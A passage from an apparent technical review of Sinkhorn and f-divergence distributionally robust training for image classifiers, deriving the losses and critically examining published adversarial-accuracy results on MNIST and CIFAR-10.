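| Chen and Lee 2024 (none) | 86.54 → 85.44 | 60.14 → 62.12 | 43.76 → 53.42 |
| Gowal 2020 (external photographs) | 89.48 → 85.93 | 66.44 → 63.39 | 50.99 → 52.14 |
| Cui 2023 (20 million synthetic) | 92.16 → 88.88 | 70.92 → 68.71 | 53.16 → 58.02 |
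| Wang 2023 (20 million synthetic) | 92.44 → 91.45 | 70.62 → 69.19 | 52.14 → 55.93 |

The two networks trained only on CIFAR-10 gained 7.5 and 9.7 points under an average budget, and two or three points under a per-image limit. The original TRADES network's gains depended on training every layer. Resetting and training only the last layer made it worse under both threats.

According to the paper's abstract, improvements are smaller after pre-training on 20 to 100 million synthetic images. The two networks pre-trained on 20 million synthetic images each gained 4.9 and 3.8 points under an average budget but lost 2.2 and 1.4 under a per-image limit. The network with external photographs did worse, gaining 1.2 points under the average budget and losing 3.1 under the per-image limit, along with 3.6 points of clean accuracy.

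These comparisons are less secure than they look. The per-image figures come from 20-step PGD with cross-entropy, under which the original TRADES network scores 57.05%, compared with 53.08% under AutoAttack. That gap is larger than any of the per-image gains. The average-budget figures come from W-PGD, the attack used in training, and the results of Le and colleagues suggest that a better attack would lower them considerably, perhaps by different amounts before and after fine-tuning. The table also compares each network only with its earlier version, not with one given 20 more epochs of ordinary TRADES.

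All the tests used r = 8/255, so we can't tell from them whether an average budget makes accuracy fall more gradually at larger perturbation sizes. Bai and colleagues attribute the drops in accuracy under a per-image limit to fine-tuning on the original images alone after pre-training on far more data. They suggest training from scratch on a loss with one term for each threat, but leave that for future work because of the computation required.

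## Sinkhorn robust optimisation: adding entropy to the transport cost

WRM moves each training image to a single worst-case point. Jie Wang, Rui Gao and Yao Xie noted that in this kind of training, the search for that point is reliable only when λ is large. They also noted that the worst-case distribution consists of isolated points, at most one more than the number of training images, whereas real data usually vary continuously. Their paper *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* replaces the transport cost with the Sinkhorn distance, so that each image spreads into a cloud of altered copies. They submitted it to *Operations Research* in September 2021, and a revised version appeared there in October 2025.

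### From the distance to a training loss

Keep WRM's cost, half the squared ℓ2 distance, and take plain volume, which favours no region, as the reference measure, as the experiments do. As in WRM, the problem splits into one search per image. For a training image x, the attacker looks for the density q of altered copies x′ that maximises

E_q[ L(θ, x′, y) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖² − λε · log q(x′) ]

The first two terms are WRM's. The third rewards spread, because log q is high where the copies crowd together.

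This problem has an exact solution. Consider the density

q\*(x′) = (1/Z) · exp( (L(θ, x′, y) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖²) / (λε) )

where Z is the constant that makes q\* integrate to one. Taking logarithms shows that the loss minus the transport penalty equals λε·(log q\* + log Z). Substituting this into the attacker's objective turns it into

λε · log Z − λε · KL(q‖q\*)

The KL divergence is zero when q = q\* and positive otherwise. The worst-case density is therefore q\*, and the attacker's best value is λε·log Z.

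The distance part of the exponent, −‖x′ − x‖²/(2ε), is that of a Gaussian with variance ε in every pixel. Up to a constant that does not depend on the network, the loss to minimise is therefore

φ_ε(θ; x, y) = λε · log M(x), with M(x) = E[ exp( L(θ, z, y)/(λε) ) ] and z drawn from N(x, εI)

For a fixed λ, the dual form of the problem contains no maximisation. Computing it involves adding Gaussian noise to the image, averaging the exponential of the loss, and taking the logarithm. The result lies between the average and the highest loss over the noise. To enforce a fixed radius, *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* adds a term proportional to λ and finds the best λ by repeatedly narrowing an interval. Its image experiment tunes λ instead of fixing the radius.

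The noise can be large without doing much harm, because its direction is random. On CIFAR-10, ε = 0.001 gives the noise on each pixel value a standard deviation of about 0.032, close to 8/255, and the noise on a whole image has an ℓ2 norm of about 1.75. It typically moves the image only about 0.03 along the gradient of the loss, whereas an ℓ2 attack with r = 0.5 can move it the full 0.5 in that direction. The size of the noise is therefore a poor guide to the perturbation size that a network will withstand.

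### A sloping loss and a curved loss

Take an image with a single pixel, and suppose that the loss is linear around it with slope g. Write u for the change x′ − x. Completing the square in the exponent of q\* gives

(g·u − (λ/2)u²)/(λε) = −(u − g/λ)²/(2ε) + constant

The worst-case density is a Gaussian with mean x + g/λ and variance ε. WRM would move the image to that same point, so entropy only adds spread around it. The training loss, L(x) + g²/(2λ), doesn't depend on ε and also matches WRM's. The two methods therefore train a network the same way wherever the loss is linear across the cloud.

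Any difference must come from curvature. Let the loss be hz²/2 at a pixel value z, put the image at x = 0, and let h be positive but smaller than λ. Moving the image costs more than it gains, so WRM leaves it at 0 and records a loss of 0, whatever the value of h. The Sinkhorn cloud is a Gaussian around 0 with variance ε/(1 − h/λ), wider than the original noise, and the loss is

φ_ε = −(λε/2) · log(1 − h/λ)

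For small h this is about εh/2, the average increase in loss that the noise alone would cause. As h approaches λ, it grows without limit. With λ = 2 and ε = 0.01, a curvature of 0.2 gives 0.00105, barely more than the 0.001 from noise alone, while a curvature of 1.8 gives 0.023, compared with 0.009 from noise alone. Sinkhorn training therefore discourages narrow dips in the loss, even when the image is at the bottom of one and the gradient is zero.

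WRM is not blind to curvature everywhere. If the loss has both slope g and curvature h at the image, the Sinkhorn loss is

φ_ε = L(x) + g²/(2(λ − h)) − (λε/2) · log(1 − h/λ)

and the first two terms are WRM's. Curvature makes a slope more costly under both losses, and only the last term comes from entropy. Wang, Gao and Xie, in *Supplementary for "Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization"*, prove the version with many dimensions for linear regression with squared error. There the Sinkhorn loss is the Wasserstein loss plus a penalty on the logarithm of a determinant. When the curvatures are small compared with λ, such a penalty is roughly ε/2 times their sum over all directions, so in an image with thousands of pixel values many slight curvatures can add up.

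### Very small and very large ε

As ε falls towards zero with λ fixed, the logarithm of the mean exponential approaches the maximum, so φ_ε approaches WRM's loss. The cloud concentrates where the penalised loss is highest.

A larger ε widens the noise and weakens the effect of the loss, since the exponent contains L/(λε). As ε grows, the density approaches pure Gaussian noise and training approaches ordinary training on noisy images, until the noise hides the images. Raising λ at a fixed ε also leads to ordinary training on noisy images, but the amount of noise stays the same.

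With any positive ε, the network trains on noisy images even if the attacker has no influence. The same happens when the problem has a fixed radius. A Sinkhorn ball that is too small is empty, and the smallest non-empty one contains only the noise-smoothed dataset. In effect, the neighbourhood is centred on the noisy dataset rather than the clean one. Clean accuracy should suffer if ε is too high, whatever the value of λ.

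### How close this is to reweighting

A KL penalty on the original images prevents the attacker from changing their pixels, but smoothing the data first removes this restriction. Smoothing replaces each image with a Gaussian cloud of variance ε, and the attacker then reweights the smoothed dataset, with a penalty of λε per unit of KL divergence. The attacker can shift weight from harmless noisy copies to harmful ones, which has much the same effect as perturbing the image.

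Xu and Zhu (2025), in *Gradient Flow Sampler-Based Distributionally Robust Optimization*, work out how similar the two worst cases are. Reweighting multiplies the smoothed density by exp(L/(λε)) and rescales the total to one. The result is a mixture of the same clouds q\* that the Sinkhorn penalty produces, and only the weight of each image's cloud differs. Under the Sinkhorn penalty, every image keeps its weight of 1/n. Under the KL penalty, image i gets a weight proportional to M(xᵢ), its mean exponential loss. The two training losses differ only in the order of the average and the logarithm:

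- Sinkhorn: λε · (1/n) Σ log M(xᵢ)
- KL on smoothed data: λε · log( (1/n) Σ M(xᵢ) )

At the same λ and ε, the KL loss is at least as large as the Sinkhorn loss, because the KL attacker can do everything the Sinkhorn attacker can and can also shift weight between images.

Images A and B from earlier, with losses of 0.1 and 2.0 and slopes of 0.4 and 2, show how much this matters. With λ = 4, the transport penalty is the same as before, and both methods centre A's cloud 0.1 away from the original and B's cloud 0.5 away. The images' Sinkhorn losses are 0.12 and 2.5. With ε = 0.25, the KL penalty gives A a weight of 0.08 and B a weight of 0.92. With ε = 0.025, it gives B almost all the weight, while the Sinkhorn penalty still gives each image 0.5. Training with a KL loss on smoothed data and a small ε could therefore concentrate on a few hard or mislabelled images.

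Fixed weights also make the Sinkhorn worst case easier to sample. One picks a training image uniformly at random and then draws an altered copy from its q\*. Xu and Zhu use Langevin sampling, among other methods, for this second step. The KL version requires M(x) for every image before the first draw, and they call M(x) intractable in practice.

### Estimating the loss from noisy copies

The dual method never samples from q\*. It draws m noisy copies z₁, …, z_m of an image from N(x, εI) and puts them into the formula:

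λε · log( (1/m) Σ exp( L(θ, zⱼ, y)/(λε) ) )

The gradient with respect to the network's weights is a weighted average of the copies' gradients, where copy j has a weight proportional to exp(L(zⱼ)/(λε)). Random copies with a higher loss therefore count more, and the method needs only their losses to determine how much, not a gradient with respect to the pixels.

The estimate is biased because the logarithm of an average differs from the average of the logarithms. With a single copy (m = 1), the logarithm cancels the exponential, and the method reduces to ordinary training on noisy images. With more copies, the estimate is still too low on average. According to *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization*, the error shrinks at least as fast as 1/m, but the number of copies needed for a useful estimate depends heavily on ε.

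For example, image B's worst-case cloud is centred 0.5 away. With ε = 0.25, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5, and many copies land near the centre. With ε = 0.0025, the standard deviation is 0.05, so the centre is ten standard deviations away and getting copies there would take an astronomical number of draws. Among 32 copies, the one furthest in the harmful direction will typically have moved about 0.1. It gets most of the weight, and the estimated loss rises by about 0.2 instead of the correct 0.5.

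If ε shrinks further with m fixed, all the copies converge to the original image and the estimated gradient approaches that of ordinary training, whereas the exact loss approaches WRM's. In Xu and Zhu's test on CIFAR-10 features, the dual method was about as robust as sampling from q\* at ε = 0.2, but at ε = 0.002 its error rate was close to that of ordinary training.

Wang, Gao and Xie reduce the cost of using many copies with a multilevel estimator. Each time, it works as follows:

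1. Pick a level ℓ between 0 and L at random, with a probability proportional to 2^(−ℓ).
2. Draw 2^ℓ noisy copies of the image.
3. For ℓ above 0, compute the gradient from all the copies, then subtract the average of the two gradients from the first and second halves. At ℓ = 0, use the single copy's gradient.
4. Divide the result by the probability of having picked ℓ.

The differences in step 3 telescope when averaged over the levels, so the estimator's expected value equals the gradient expected from 2^L copies. With L = 8, the estimator uses about 4.5 copies per draw on average and has the same bias as 256 copies. This makes a large m practical, but it does not help when even 2^L copies would miss the worst-case region.

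When the loss is convex in the weights, the proven number of samples needed to come within δ of the lowest possible loss grows as δ⁻³ for the direct estimator and about δ⁻² for the multilevel one. The multilevel rate matches ordinary training up to logarithmic factors. For smooth losses that are not convex, as in deep networks, a 2024 talk on *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* gives δ⁻⁶ for the direct estimator and δ⁻⁴ for the multilevel one.

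The convex analysis assumes that the loss never exceeds some bound B, which Wang describes as a common assumption in work on the dual, but the cross-entropy loss used to train image classifiers has no such bound. Even with a bound, the exponentials of two copies can differ by a factor of e^(B/(λε)), which is e⁵⁰ for B = 5 and λε = 0.1. A rate stated in δ alone does not show how quickly computation grows as ε falls. Sinkhorn training avoids WRM's requirement for a large λ, but with a small ε it relies on random sampling to find roughly the same point that WRM looks for by gradient ascent.

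### The experiment on image features

Wang, Gao and Xie tested the loss on image classification without training a deep network with it. For the preprint, they used a ResNet-18 already trained on ImageNet to turn each image into 512 numbers, or features, and then trained a linear classifier (multi-class logistic regression) on them. The attacks also acted on the features, not the pixels, so r in this experiment is a distance in feature space and cannot be compared with a pixel change of 8/255. A small change to the pixels may move the features a long way, and some altered feature vectors may not correspond to any image.

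The experiments compared six ways to train the classifier: ordinary training, KL-DRO on the original feature vectors, and two versions each of Wasserstein and Sinkhorn DRO. The "1-" versions use the ℓ1 length of a move as the transport cost, and the "2-" versions use half its squared ℓ2 length. The test attacks were 15-step PGD in ℓ1 and in ℓ2, and random Laplace and Gaussian noise.

The journal version changed both the datasets and the perturbation sizes. The supplement states the new sizes as multiples of a scale factor s, without a value for it:

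| | Preprint | Journal version |
|---|---|---|
| Datasets | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, STL-10, tinyImageNet | MNIST, CIFAR-10, STL-10, tinyImageNet |
| ℓ1 attack, r | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.012s |
| ℓ2 attack, r | 0 to 1 | 0 to 0.032s |
| Laplace noise per feature | 0 to 0.002 × vector length | 0 to 0.008s |
| Gaussian noise per feature | 0 to 0.002 × vector length | 0 to 0.2s |

STL-10 has larger photographs in ten classes and only 5,000 training images, while tinyImageNet has 200 classes and 90,000 training images.

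In the preprint, every method made more errors as the perturbations grew, but the error rates of both Sinkhorn versions rose more slowly than those of the other four methods. This held on all four datasets and for all four kinds of perturbation, and it suggests that the Sinkhorn advantage is greatest at the larger sizes. *Sinkhorn Distributionally Robust Optimization* plots the error rates as curves without listing the values, so readers can see the ordering but cannot reliably measure the margin at any given r.

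Sinkhorn training was also faster than Wasserstein training. Wang and colleagues report these average times for 30 passes through the training data, in seconds:

| Training | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | tinyImageNet | STL-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 37.2 | 31.6 | 58.1 | 3.42 |
| KL-DRO | 60.1 | 51.7 | 102 | 5.15 |
| 1-Wasserstein | 154 | 133 | 248 | 13.5 |
| 1-Sinkhorn | 94.1 | 98.3 | 153 | 10.1 |
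| 2-Wasserstein | 166 | 140 | 259 | 14.2 |
| 2-Sinkhorn | 84.0 | 80.6 | 143 | 8.61 |

The attacks are probably sound, because the classifier is linear and so has no masked gradients that could make PGD fail. With a weight vector w_k for each class k, an ℓ2 attack of size r can change a correct label y only if some wrong class k satisfies (w_y − w_k)·x ≤ r‖w_y − w_k‖₂. This condition gives the exact accuracy curve, which could be used to check the plots.

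The Wasserstein baselines are less convincing. Wang, Gao and Xie trained them with a heuristic modelled on WRM, which they report was slow and did not produce satisfactory classifiers. The 1-Wasserstein problem is degenerate at a fixed λ. This classifier's loss is convex in the features and has a bounded slope, so if λ exceeds the steepest slope, the optimal perturbation is zero and the method reduces to ordinary training. If λ is smaller, the search can diverge. The 2-Wasserstein problem is better behaved, but only when λ is large. Some of the gap between the Wasserstein and Sinkhorn curves may therefore come from the solver.

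The comparison with KL-DRO fairly tests reweighting samples against moving them, since this version of KL-DRO has no smoothing and never alters a feature vector. It does not show how a KL loss on smoothed data would have performed, even though that loss is more similar to Sinkhorn DRO than the unsmoothed version is.

The comparison also omits ordinary training on noisy features. During training, the 2-Sinkhorn loss adds Gaussian noise to the features and the 1-Sinkhorn loss adds Laplace noise, and two of the four tests add the same kinds of noise. A classifier trained on noisy copies with no attacker might have done nearly as well on those two tests. Sinkhorn training reduces to this when λ is very large. Noise alone should help less against the PGD attacks, because random copies move so little in the direction an attacker would choose. Without this baseline, however, the experiment cannot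 separate the effect of the noise from the effect of favouring copies with a high loss.

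## f-divergence against Sinkhorn losses on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Wang, Gao and Xie used only image features to compare Sinkhorn training with reweighting, and published the results as curves. Yang, Zhou and Lu made a similar comparison in *Nested Stochastic Algorithm for Generalized Sinkhorn distance-Regularized Distributionally Robust Optimization*, but reported accuracy figures and, on MNIST, trained a whole network on the pixels. They compared their own Sinkhorn loss with an f-divergence loss, plain training on unaltered images and, in the latest version, the Sinkhorn loss of Wang and colleagues. Yang lists the paper as submitted to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in 2025. The first version, *Nested SGD for Sinkhorn DRO* (March 2025), reports quite different accuracy figures.

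### Why an f-divergence can only reweight

Under other f-divergences, as under the KL penalty, the attacker can reweight the training images but not alter them. An altered copy has probability zero under the training distribution P, and multiplying by dQ/dP leaves it at zero. Yang and colleagues give the example of a face detector whose training set leaves out minority groups. Reweighting that set will not prepare the detector for those groups.

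Their own Sinkhorn loss uses the χ² divergence, f(t) = (t − 1)². As a penalty on the original images, this divergence would give image i the weight

wᵢ = (1/n) · max(0, 1 + (Lᵢ − η)/(2λ))

where Lᵢ is the image's loss and η is the number that makes the weights sum to one. The weights rise in a straight line with the loss, whereas KL weights rise exponentially. For images A and B from earlier, with losses of 0.1 and 2.0 and λ = 1, the χ² weights are 0.26 and 0.74, compared with 0.13 and 0.87 under KL.

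Once the network fits both images, with losses of, say, 0.01 and 0.05, the χ² weights are 0.495 and 0.505. So unless λ is very small, reweighted training becomes nearly the same as ordinary training as the fit improves.

### The generalised Sinkhorn distance

Yang and colleagues keep the transport cost of the Sinkhorn distance but replace its KL term with any f-divergence:

W(P, Q) = min over π of { E_π[ c(x, x′) ] + ε · D_f(π ‖ P⊗ν) }

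The divergence now compares transport plans, and the reference distribution ν can cover images outside the training set. In the experiments, ν is a Gaussian cloud around each training image, so the attacker reweights noisy copies instead of the originals. The training loss for one image is

φ(θ; x, y) = min over η of { η + λε · E_z[ f\*( (L(θ, z, y) − λc(x, z) − η)/(λε) ) ] }

where z is a noisy copy and f\*(s) is the largest value of st − f(t) over t ≥ 0. With the KL divergence, this minimum works out to the log of an average exponential, as in the Sinkhorn dual of Wang and colleagues. With χ², the high-loss copies dominate less. At the MNIST settings of λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.8, take two copies whose losses, less the transport penalty, differ by 0.4. The worse copy gets 62.5% of the weight under χ² and 73% under KL.

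The nested stochastic gradient method alternates between updating η and updating the network. For each training image in a batch, it draws a few noisy copies (four on MNIST, two on CIFAR-10) and takes several gradient steps on that image's η (20 on MNIST, 5 on CIFAR-10). It then updates the network using the copies' gradients, each weighted by the slope of f\* at that copy. The steps on η take little compute because η is a single number and needs no backpropagation. Yang and colleagues prove that an error in η's gradient changes the network's gradient by at most a constant times that error. The method needs on the order of δ⁻⁴ network updates to reduce the gradient to size δ, or δ⁻⁸ samples if it draws one at a time. The proof requires a smooth loss but, unlike the convex analysis by Wang and colleagues, allows it to be non-convex and unbounded.

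### The first set of results

The MNIST model is LeNet, a small convolutional network from the 1990s. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-50 already trained on ImageNet to compress each image into 250 features, then trained a logistic regression on those. The CIFAR-10 sizes are therefore distances in feature space. *Nested SGD for Sinkhorn DRO* gives these accuracies, in per cent:

| Model and attack | r | Sinkhorn | f-divergence | Plain |
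|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, clean | 0 | 97.3 | 95.2 | 96.2 |
| LeNet, FGSM | 0.15 | 96.0 | 83.8 | 89.2 |
| | 0.3 | 89.5 | 55.4 | 73.0 |
| LeNet, ℓ∞ PGD, 30 steps | 0.05 | 85.1 | 81.9 | 57.5 |
| | 0.2 | 84.9 | 80.6 | 55.8 |
| | 0.35 | 83.5 | 79.5 | 54.6 |
| LeNet, ℓ2 PGD, 30 steps | 0.1 | 85.4 | 81.6 | 58.8 |
| | 0.2 | 85.4 | 81.6 | 58.8 |
| | 0.4 | 85.4 | 81.6 | 58.5 |
| LeNet, MIM, 30 steps | 0.1 | 83.6 | 74.9 | 47.4 |
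| | 0.2 | 79.7 | 66.9 | 36.1 |
| | 0.4 | 72.1 | 50.6 | 16.3 |
| Logistic, clean | 0 | 76.7 | 77.6 | 70.8 |
| Logistic, FGSM | 0.01 | 75.1 | 71.1 | 61.7 |
| | 0.02 | 73.2 | 63.4 | 52.3 |
| Logistic, ℓ∞ PGD, 20 steps | 0.05 | 75.2 | 71.5 | 61.7 |
| | 0.2 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 33.6 |
| | 0.35 | 58.8 | 27.0 | 9.5 |

The LeNet trained with the Sinkhorn loss performs best under every attack, and its lead mostly grows with the perturbation size r. The ranking of the other two, trained with the f-divergence loss and with plain training, varies. The f-divergence network is 18 points behind the plainly trained one under FGSM at r = 0.3 but 34 points ahead under MIM at r = 0.4.

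This reversal is weak evidence about the losses, because both attacks search an ℓ∞ ball and the ball at r = 0.3 contains the one at r = 0.2. If MIM cuts the plainly trained network to 36.1% accuracy at r = 0.2, the network's true accuracy at r = 0.3 can't be much higher on a comparable set of test images, so the 73.0% under FGSM is far too high. On these figures, the plain network is probably the weaker of the two at r = 0.3, and the single FGSM step missed most of its adversarial examples.

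The PGD results look no better. ℓ∞ PGD lowers the Sinkhorn LeNet's accuracy by 12 points at r = 0.05 and by less than two more at r = 0.35. The plainly trained network loses only three more points over the same range, though a perturbation seven times larger should do far more damage to a network with no protection. The ℓ2 results hardly change between r = 0.1 and 0.4. The f-divergence network keeps 79.5% accuracy under 30 steps of PGD at r = 0.35 but only 55.4% under one FGSM step at r = 0.3, so PGD missed at least 24 points' worth of errors that FGSM found with less computation and a smaller radius.

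The logistic regressions have the same problem. One FGSM step at r = 0.02 hurt all three classifiers more than 20 PGD steps at r = 0.05. This is harder to explain for a linear classifier, which has no jagged loss surface where PGD could get stuck.

### Attacks "during model initialization"

The first version says the attacks generated the adversarial test images "during model initialization". Read literally, this means that Yang and colleagues computed the attacks on each model's untrained starting weights, then tested the trained model on the resulting images. The wording is ambiguous, but this reading would explain several of the odd patterns.

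These would be transfer attacks from an untrained network. Its gradients have little to do with the features that the trained network relies on, so extra steps or a larger r might add little damage. FGSM could also do more damage than PGD, just as it outperformed its iterative version in the transfer tests of Dong and colleagues.

Attacking the initial weights could also have made the Sinkhorn LeNet look more robust. In the latest version, it trains with a learning rate of 0.005, while the f-divergence and plain networks use 0.001. A higher rate usually moves the weights further from their initial values, which should make attacks on those initial values transfer less well to the trained network. If the first version used similar rates, some of the apparent robustness could come from this distance.

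Even untrained weights would not explain everything, because an attack that does nothing should leave accuracy near its clean value. The plainly trained model's accuracy fell from 96.2% to 58.8% under an ℓ2 perturbation of only 0.1, so something else must have altered the images, or the tests must have differed in some other way.

### The revised results

In the latest version, Yang and colleagues attack each model at its final weights. They also changed nearly all the perturbation sizes and replaced every figure. In the table below, "Sinkhorn (new)" is their own loss and "Sinkhorn (Wang)" is the earlier one with the KL term:

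| Model and attack | r | Sinkhorn (new) | f-divergence | Plain | Sinkhorn (Wang) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeNet, clean | 0 | 96.8 | 94.6 | 95.5 | 95.9 |
| LeNet, FGSM | 0.02 | 89.8 | 60.3 | 79.2 | 83.1 |
| | 0.05 | 65.6 | 16.9 | 40.0 | 52.5 |
| LeNet, ℓ∞ PGD, 20 steps | 0.01 | 94.3 | 84.0 | 90.8 | 91.5 |
| | 0.02 | 91.3 | 62.3 | 81.2 | 85.1 |
| | 0.05 | 66.2 | 7.9 | 34.3 | 46.6 |
| LeNet, ℓ2 PGD, 30 steps | 0.5 | 92.5 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 87.1 |
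| | 0.8 | 87.1 | 46.2 | 73.5 | 74.2 |
| | 1.2 | 74.0 | 18.9 | 51.4 | 55.5 |
| LeNet, MIM, 30 steps | 0.01 | 80.6 | 42.5 | 20.2 | 83.2 |
| | 0.02 | 76.2 | 31.9 | 15.2 | 76.6 |
| | 0.05 | 58.0 | 10.6 | 4.8 | 52.1 |
| Logistic, clean | 0 | 75.3 | 77.0 | 73.3 | 77.1 |
| Logistic, FGSM | 0.01 | 67.1 | 63.8 | 60.7 | 65.6 |
| | 0.02 | 58.1 | 46.1 | 45.7 | 54.0 |
| Logistic, ℓ∞ PGD, 20 steps | 0.01 | 68.2 | 66.0 | 62.2 | 66.9 |
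| | 0.02 | 60.5 | 53.3 | 51.0 | 57.9 |
| | 0.03 | 50.6 | 37.9 | 38.1 | 45.5 |

ℓ∞ PGD at r = 0.05 is the only LeNet setting that appears in both versions. From the earlier version to the later one, accuracy in this setting falls from 81.9% to 7.9% with the f-divergence loss, from 57.5% to 34.3% with plain training and from 85.1% to 66.2% with Sinkhorn training, even though the later attack takes 20 steps instead of 30. The f-divergence loss did better than plain training here in the earlier version but does worse in the later one. In the later version's LeNet results, it does worse than plain training under FGSM and both kinds of PGD, and better only under MIM.

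The curves under FGSM and PGD now fall steadily, as expected, but the MIM results are hard to believe. At r = 0.01, an attacker can shift a pixel by about 2.5 of its 255 brightness steps. Plain training keeps 90.8% accuracy under PGD at this size but 20.2% under MIM, although the two attacks should nearly agree in a white-box test. The MIM curve for plain training also has the shape of the old PGD curves, with a huge drop at the smallest size and much less after it.

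An attack that made the same change at every r would produce that shape. Yang and colleagues rescale MNIST pixels to between −1 and 1, so an attack that clipped images to the usual range of 0 to 1 would turn the black background grey at every r. This explanation is a guess, but checking their published code could settle it. Until someone explains these rows, the f-divergence network's advantage under MIM is poor evidence that reweighting gives any protection.

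PGD is weaker than it should be at r = 0.02, where it leaves every model with higher accuracy than FGSM does, by up to seven points for the f-divergence logistic regression. The true accuracies must therefore be lower than those in the PGD rows, but the new Sinkhorn loss gives higher accuracy than plain training and the f-divergence loss under either attack.

### Learning rates and noise

Yang and colleagues suspect that the f-divergence LeNet did badly because its loss is hard to optimise with plain stochastic gradient descent. This seems more likely than the reweighting itself causing harm, because the weights it assigns should be nearly equal once a network fits MNIST. The network's clean accuracy of 94.6% also suggests that it was not fully trained, since every network in the MNIST experiment of Sinha and colleagues reached at least 99%.

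The logistic regressions are a fairer test of reweighting. The f-divergence classifier is nearly four points more accurate than the plainly trained one on clean features, but the two are level under FGSM at r = 0.02 and under PGD at r = 0.03. Both Sinkhorn classifiers used the same learning rate as the f-divergence one, 0.08, and at r = 0.03 they are 8 and 13 points ahead of it. Reweighting seems to have improved clean accuracy a little, but not robustness at the larger perturbation sizes. With 1,500 test images, sampling error is a little over one point, too small to account for the Sinkhorn lead.

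On LeNet, the new Sinkhorn loss used five times the learning rate of the others, so its 32-point lead over plain training under PGD at r = 0.05 combines the effects of the loss and the learning rate. Wang and colleagues' Sinkhorn loss used the same rate as plain training, 0.001, and led it by 12 points at that perturbation size, which is the cleaner estimate of what Sinkhorn training adds. The 20-point gap between the two Sinkhorn networks may come more from the learning rate than from the χ² divergence, because Yang and colleagues found in a separate test on the CIFAR-10 features that χ² and KL gave about the same robustness.

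Noise alone may explain much of the remaining gain. On MNIST, the copies have Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 on each of 1,024 pixels. Nearly all of them lie about 4.8 from the original in ℓ2 distance, give or take 0.1, so the transport penalty is nearly the same for every copy. With λ = 0.5 and ε = 0.8, the four copies get similar weights unless their losses differ by several tenths. Such differences should be rare once the network fits the data, so the method is then close to ordinary training on noisy digits. Yang and colleagues did not test that baseline.

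They also did not test PGD training or WRM. The MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues had 89.3% accuracy under PGD at r = 0.3, while the best LeNet here has 66.2% at r = 0.05, which is only 0.025 in the usual units if the attacks act on the rescaled pixels. The architectures differ, but the gap is very large. The revised results support only the narrow claim that training on noisy copies with a Sinkhorn loss makes small models more robust to small perturbations than plain training or reweighting does. They give no reason to prefer it to ordinary adversarial training, and the first version's high accuracies at r = 0.3 and above should not count as evidence of robustness at those sizes.

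## Sampling worst-case data with gradient flows: tests on CIFAR-10 features

The Sinkhorn methods described so far rely on random noise to reach the worst-case region, and they miss it if the noise is small and the region is far away. In October 2025, Xu and Zhu posted a method that moves the copies towards that region using WRM's gradient ascent plus random noise. They presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in 2026.

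### Moving the copies

The training loop draws samples from the worst-case density q\* derived earlier, one training image at a time:

1. Pick a training image x at random and make m copies of it.
2. Move each copy T steps by Langevin sampling, so that its final position is roughly a random draw from q\*.
3. Average the gradients of the ordinary loss over the moved copies, and update θ with that average.

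Each Langevin step in the second stage is

xₜ₊₁ = xₜ + η∇ₓL(θ, xₜ, y) − ηλ(xₜ − x) + √(2ηλε) · ξₜ

Here η is the step size and ξₜ is fresh Gaussian noise with variance one in every coordinate. The gradient term moves the copy towards a higher loss. The next term pulls it back towards the original image, more strongly the further it has gone. The last term adds random noise, and its size depends on the product λε, which also sets how sharply q\* peaks. The noise scales with the square root of η because the variances of independent steps add, so halving η and taking twice as many steps leaves the total noise variance unchanged.

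Xu and Zhu write τ for 1/λ, and their entropy parameter is twice the ε used here. The values of 0.2 and 0.002 given earlier for their CIFAR-10 test were in their notation and correspond to ε = 0.1 and ε = 0.001. All settings below are in our notation. One formula for q\* in the latest version of their paper lacks a factor of 2τ in the exponent, but the appendix includes it and the update rule agrees with the appendix.

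For image B, with a slope of 2 and λ = 4, the centre of the worst-case cloud is 0.5 away. With η = 0.01, each step closes 4% of the remaining distance on average. The copies have moved about 0.17 after 10 steps and 0.49 after 100, whereas the dual method's furthest copy typically moved only about 0.1. With ε = 0.0025, the spread of the gradient-flow copies settles at about 0.05, as it should.

Setting ε = 0 removes the noise and leaves exactly WRM's ascent step. All m copies then follow the same path, so one is enough. With noise, a copy can escape a local peak that would trap WRM, and the sampler converges even when λ is too small for WRM's guarantee. Wang considers this the main computational advantage of Sinkhorn training.

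Sampling may take far too long, though. The proofs assume that q\* satisfies a log-Sobolev inequality, which makes Langevin sampling approach q\* at an exponential rate that is slower when the inequality's constant α is small. For a loss that varies by at most B, Wang proves the inequality with α = e^(−4B/(λε))/ε. With λ = 20 and B = 2, the exponent is −4 at ε = 0.1 but −400 at ε = 0.001. So with little entropy, this guarantee is useless in practice. A better guarantee holds if λ is large enough to give q\* a single peak, but WRM needs that same condition.

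If a badly chosen λ makes the final samples look unrealistic, Xu and Zhu suggest training on the samples from an earlier step, which doesn't require running the sampler again. For image B, stopping after 10 steps would give the milder change of 0.17. Both λ and the number of steps then limit the size of the changes, so it is harder to attribute a result to λ alone.

### Other samplers for the same density

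A gradient flow is a path that lowers some quantity as steeply as possible. Langevin sampling is a gradient flow that lowers the KL divergence from the current cloud of copies to q\*. The steepest direction depends on how one measures the distance between two clouds. Langevin sampling follows the steepest path under the Wasserstein distance, where a cloud can change only by moving its points.

The Wasserstein-Fisher-Rao (WFR) distance also lets the points gain and lose weight. After each Langevin step, the algorithm updates the weight w of a copy at x′:

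w ← w^(1 − η_w·λε) · exp( η_w · (L(θ, x′, y) − (λ/2)‖x′ − x‖²) )

Here η_w is a separate step size for the weights. The algorithm then rescales the weights to sum to one, which shifts weight towards copies with a high penalised loss. When a copy's weight falls below a threshold, the algorithm moves the copy to the position of another chosen at random and splits their combined weight equally. This birth-and-death rule avoids further computation on copies stuck at poor local peaks.

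The Langevin steps already put more copies where q\* is high, so adding the weights probably favours high-loss points more than q\* does. The WFR version may therefore train the model against a somewhat harsher distribution than the Sinkhorn worst case.

Stein variational gradient descent uses randomness only to choose the starting points. After that, it moves all m copies together:

xᵢ ← xᵢ + η · (1/m) Σⱼ [ k(xⱼ, xᵢ)·∇log q\*(xⱼ) + ∇k(xⱼ, xᵢ) ]

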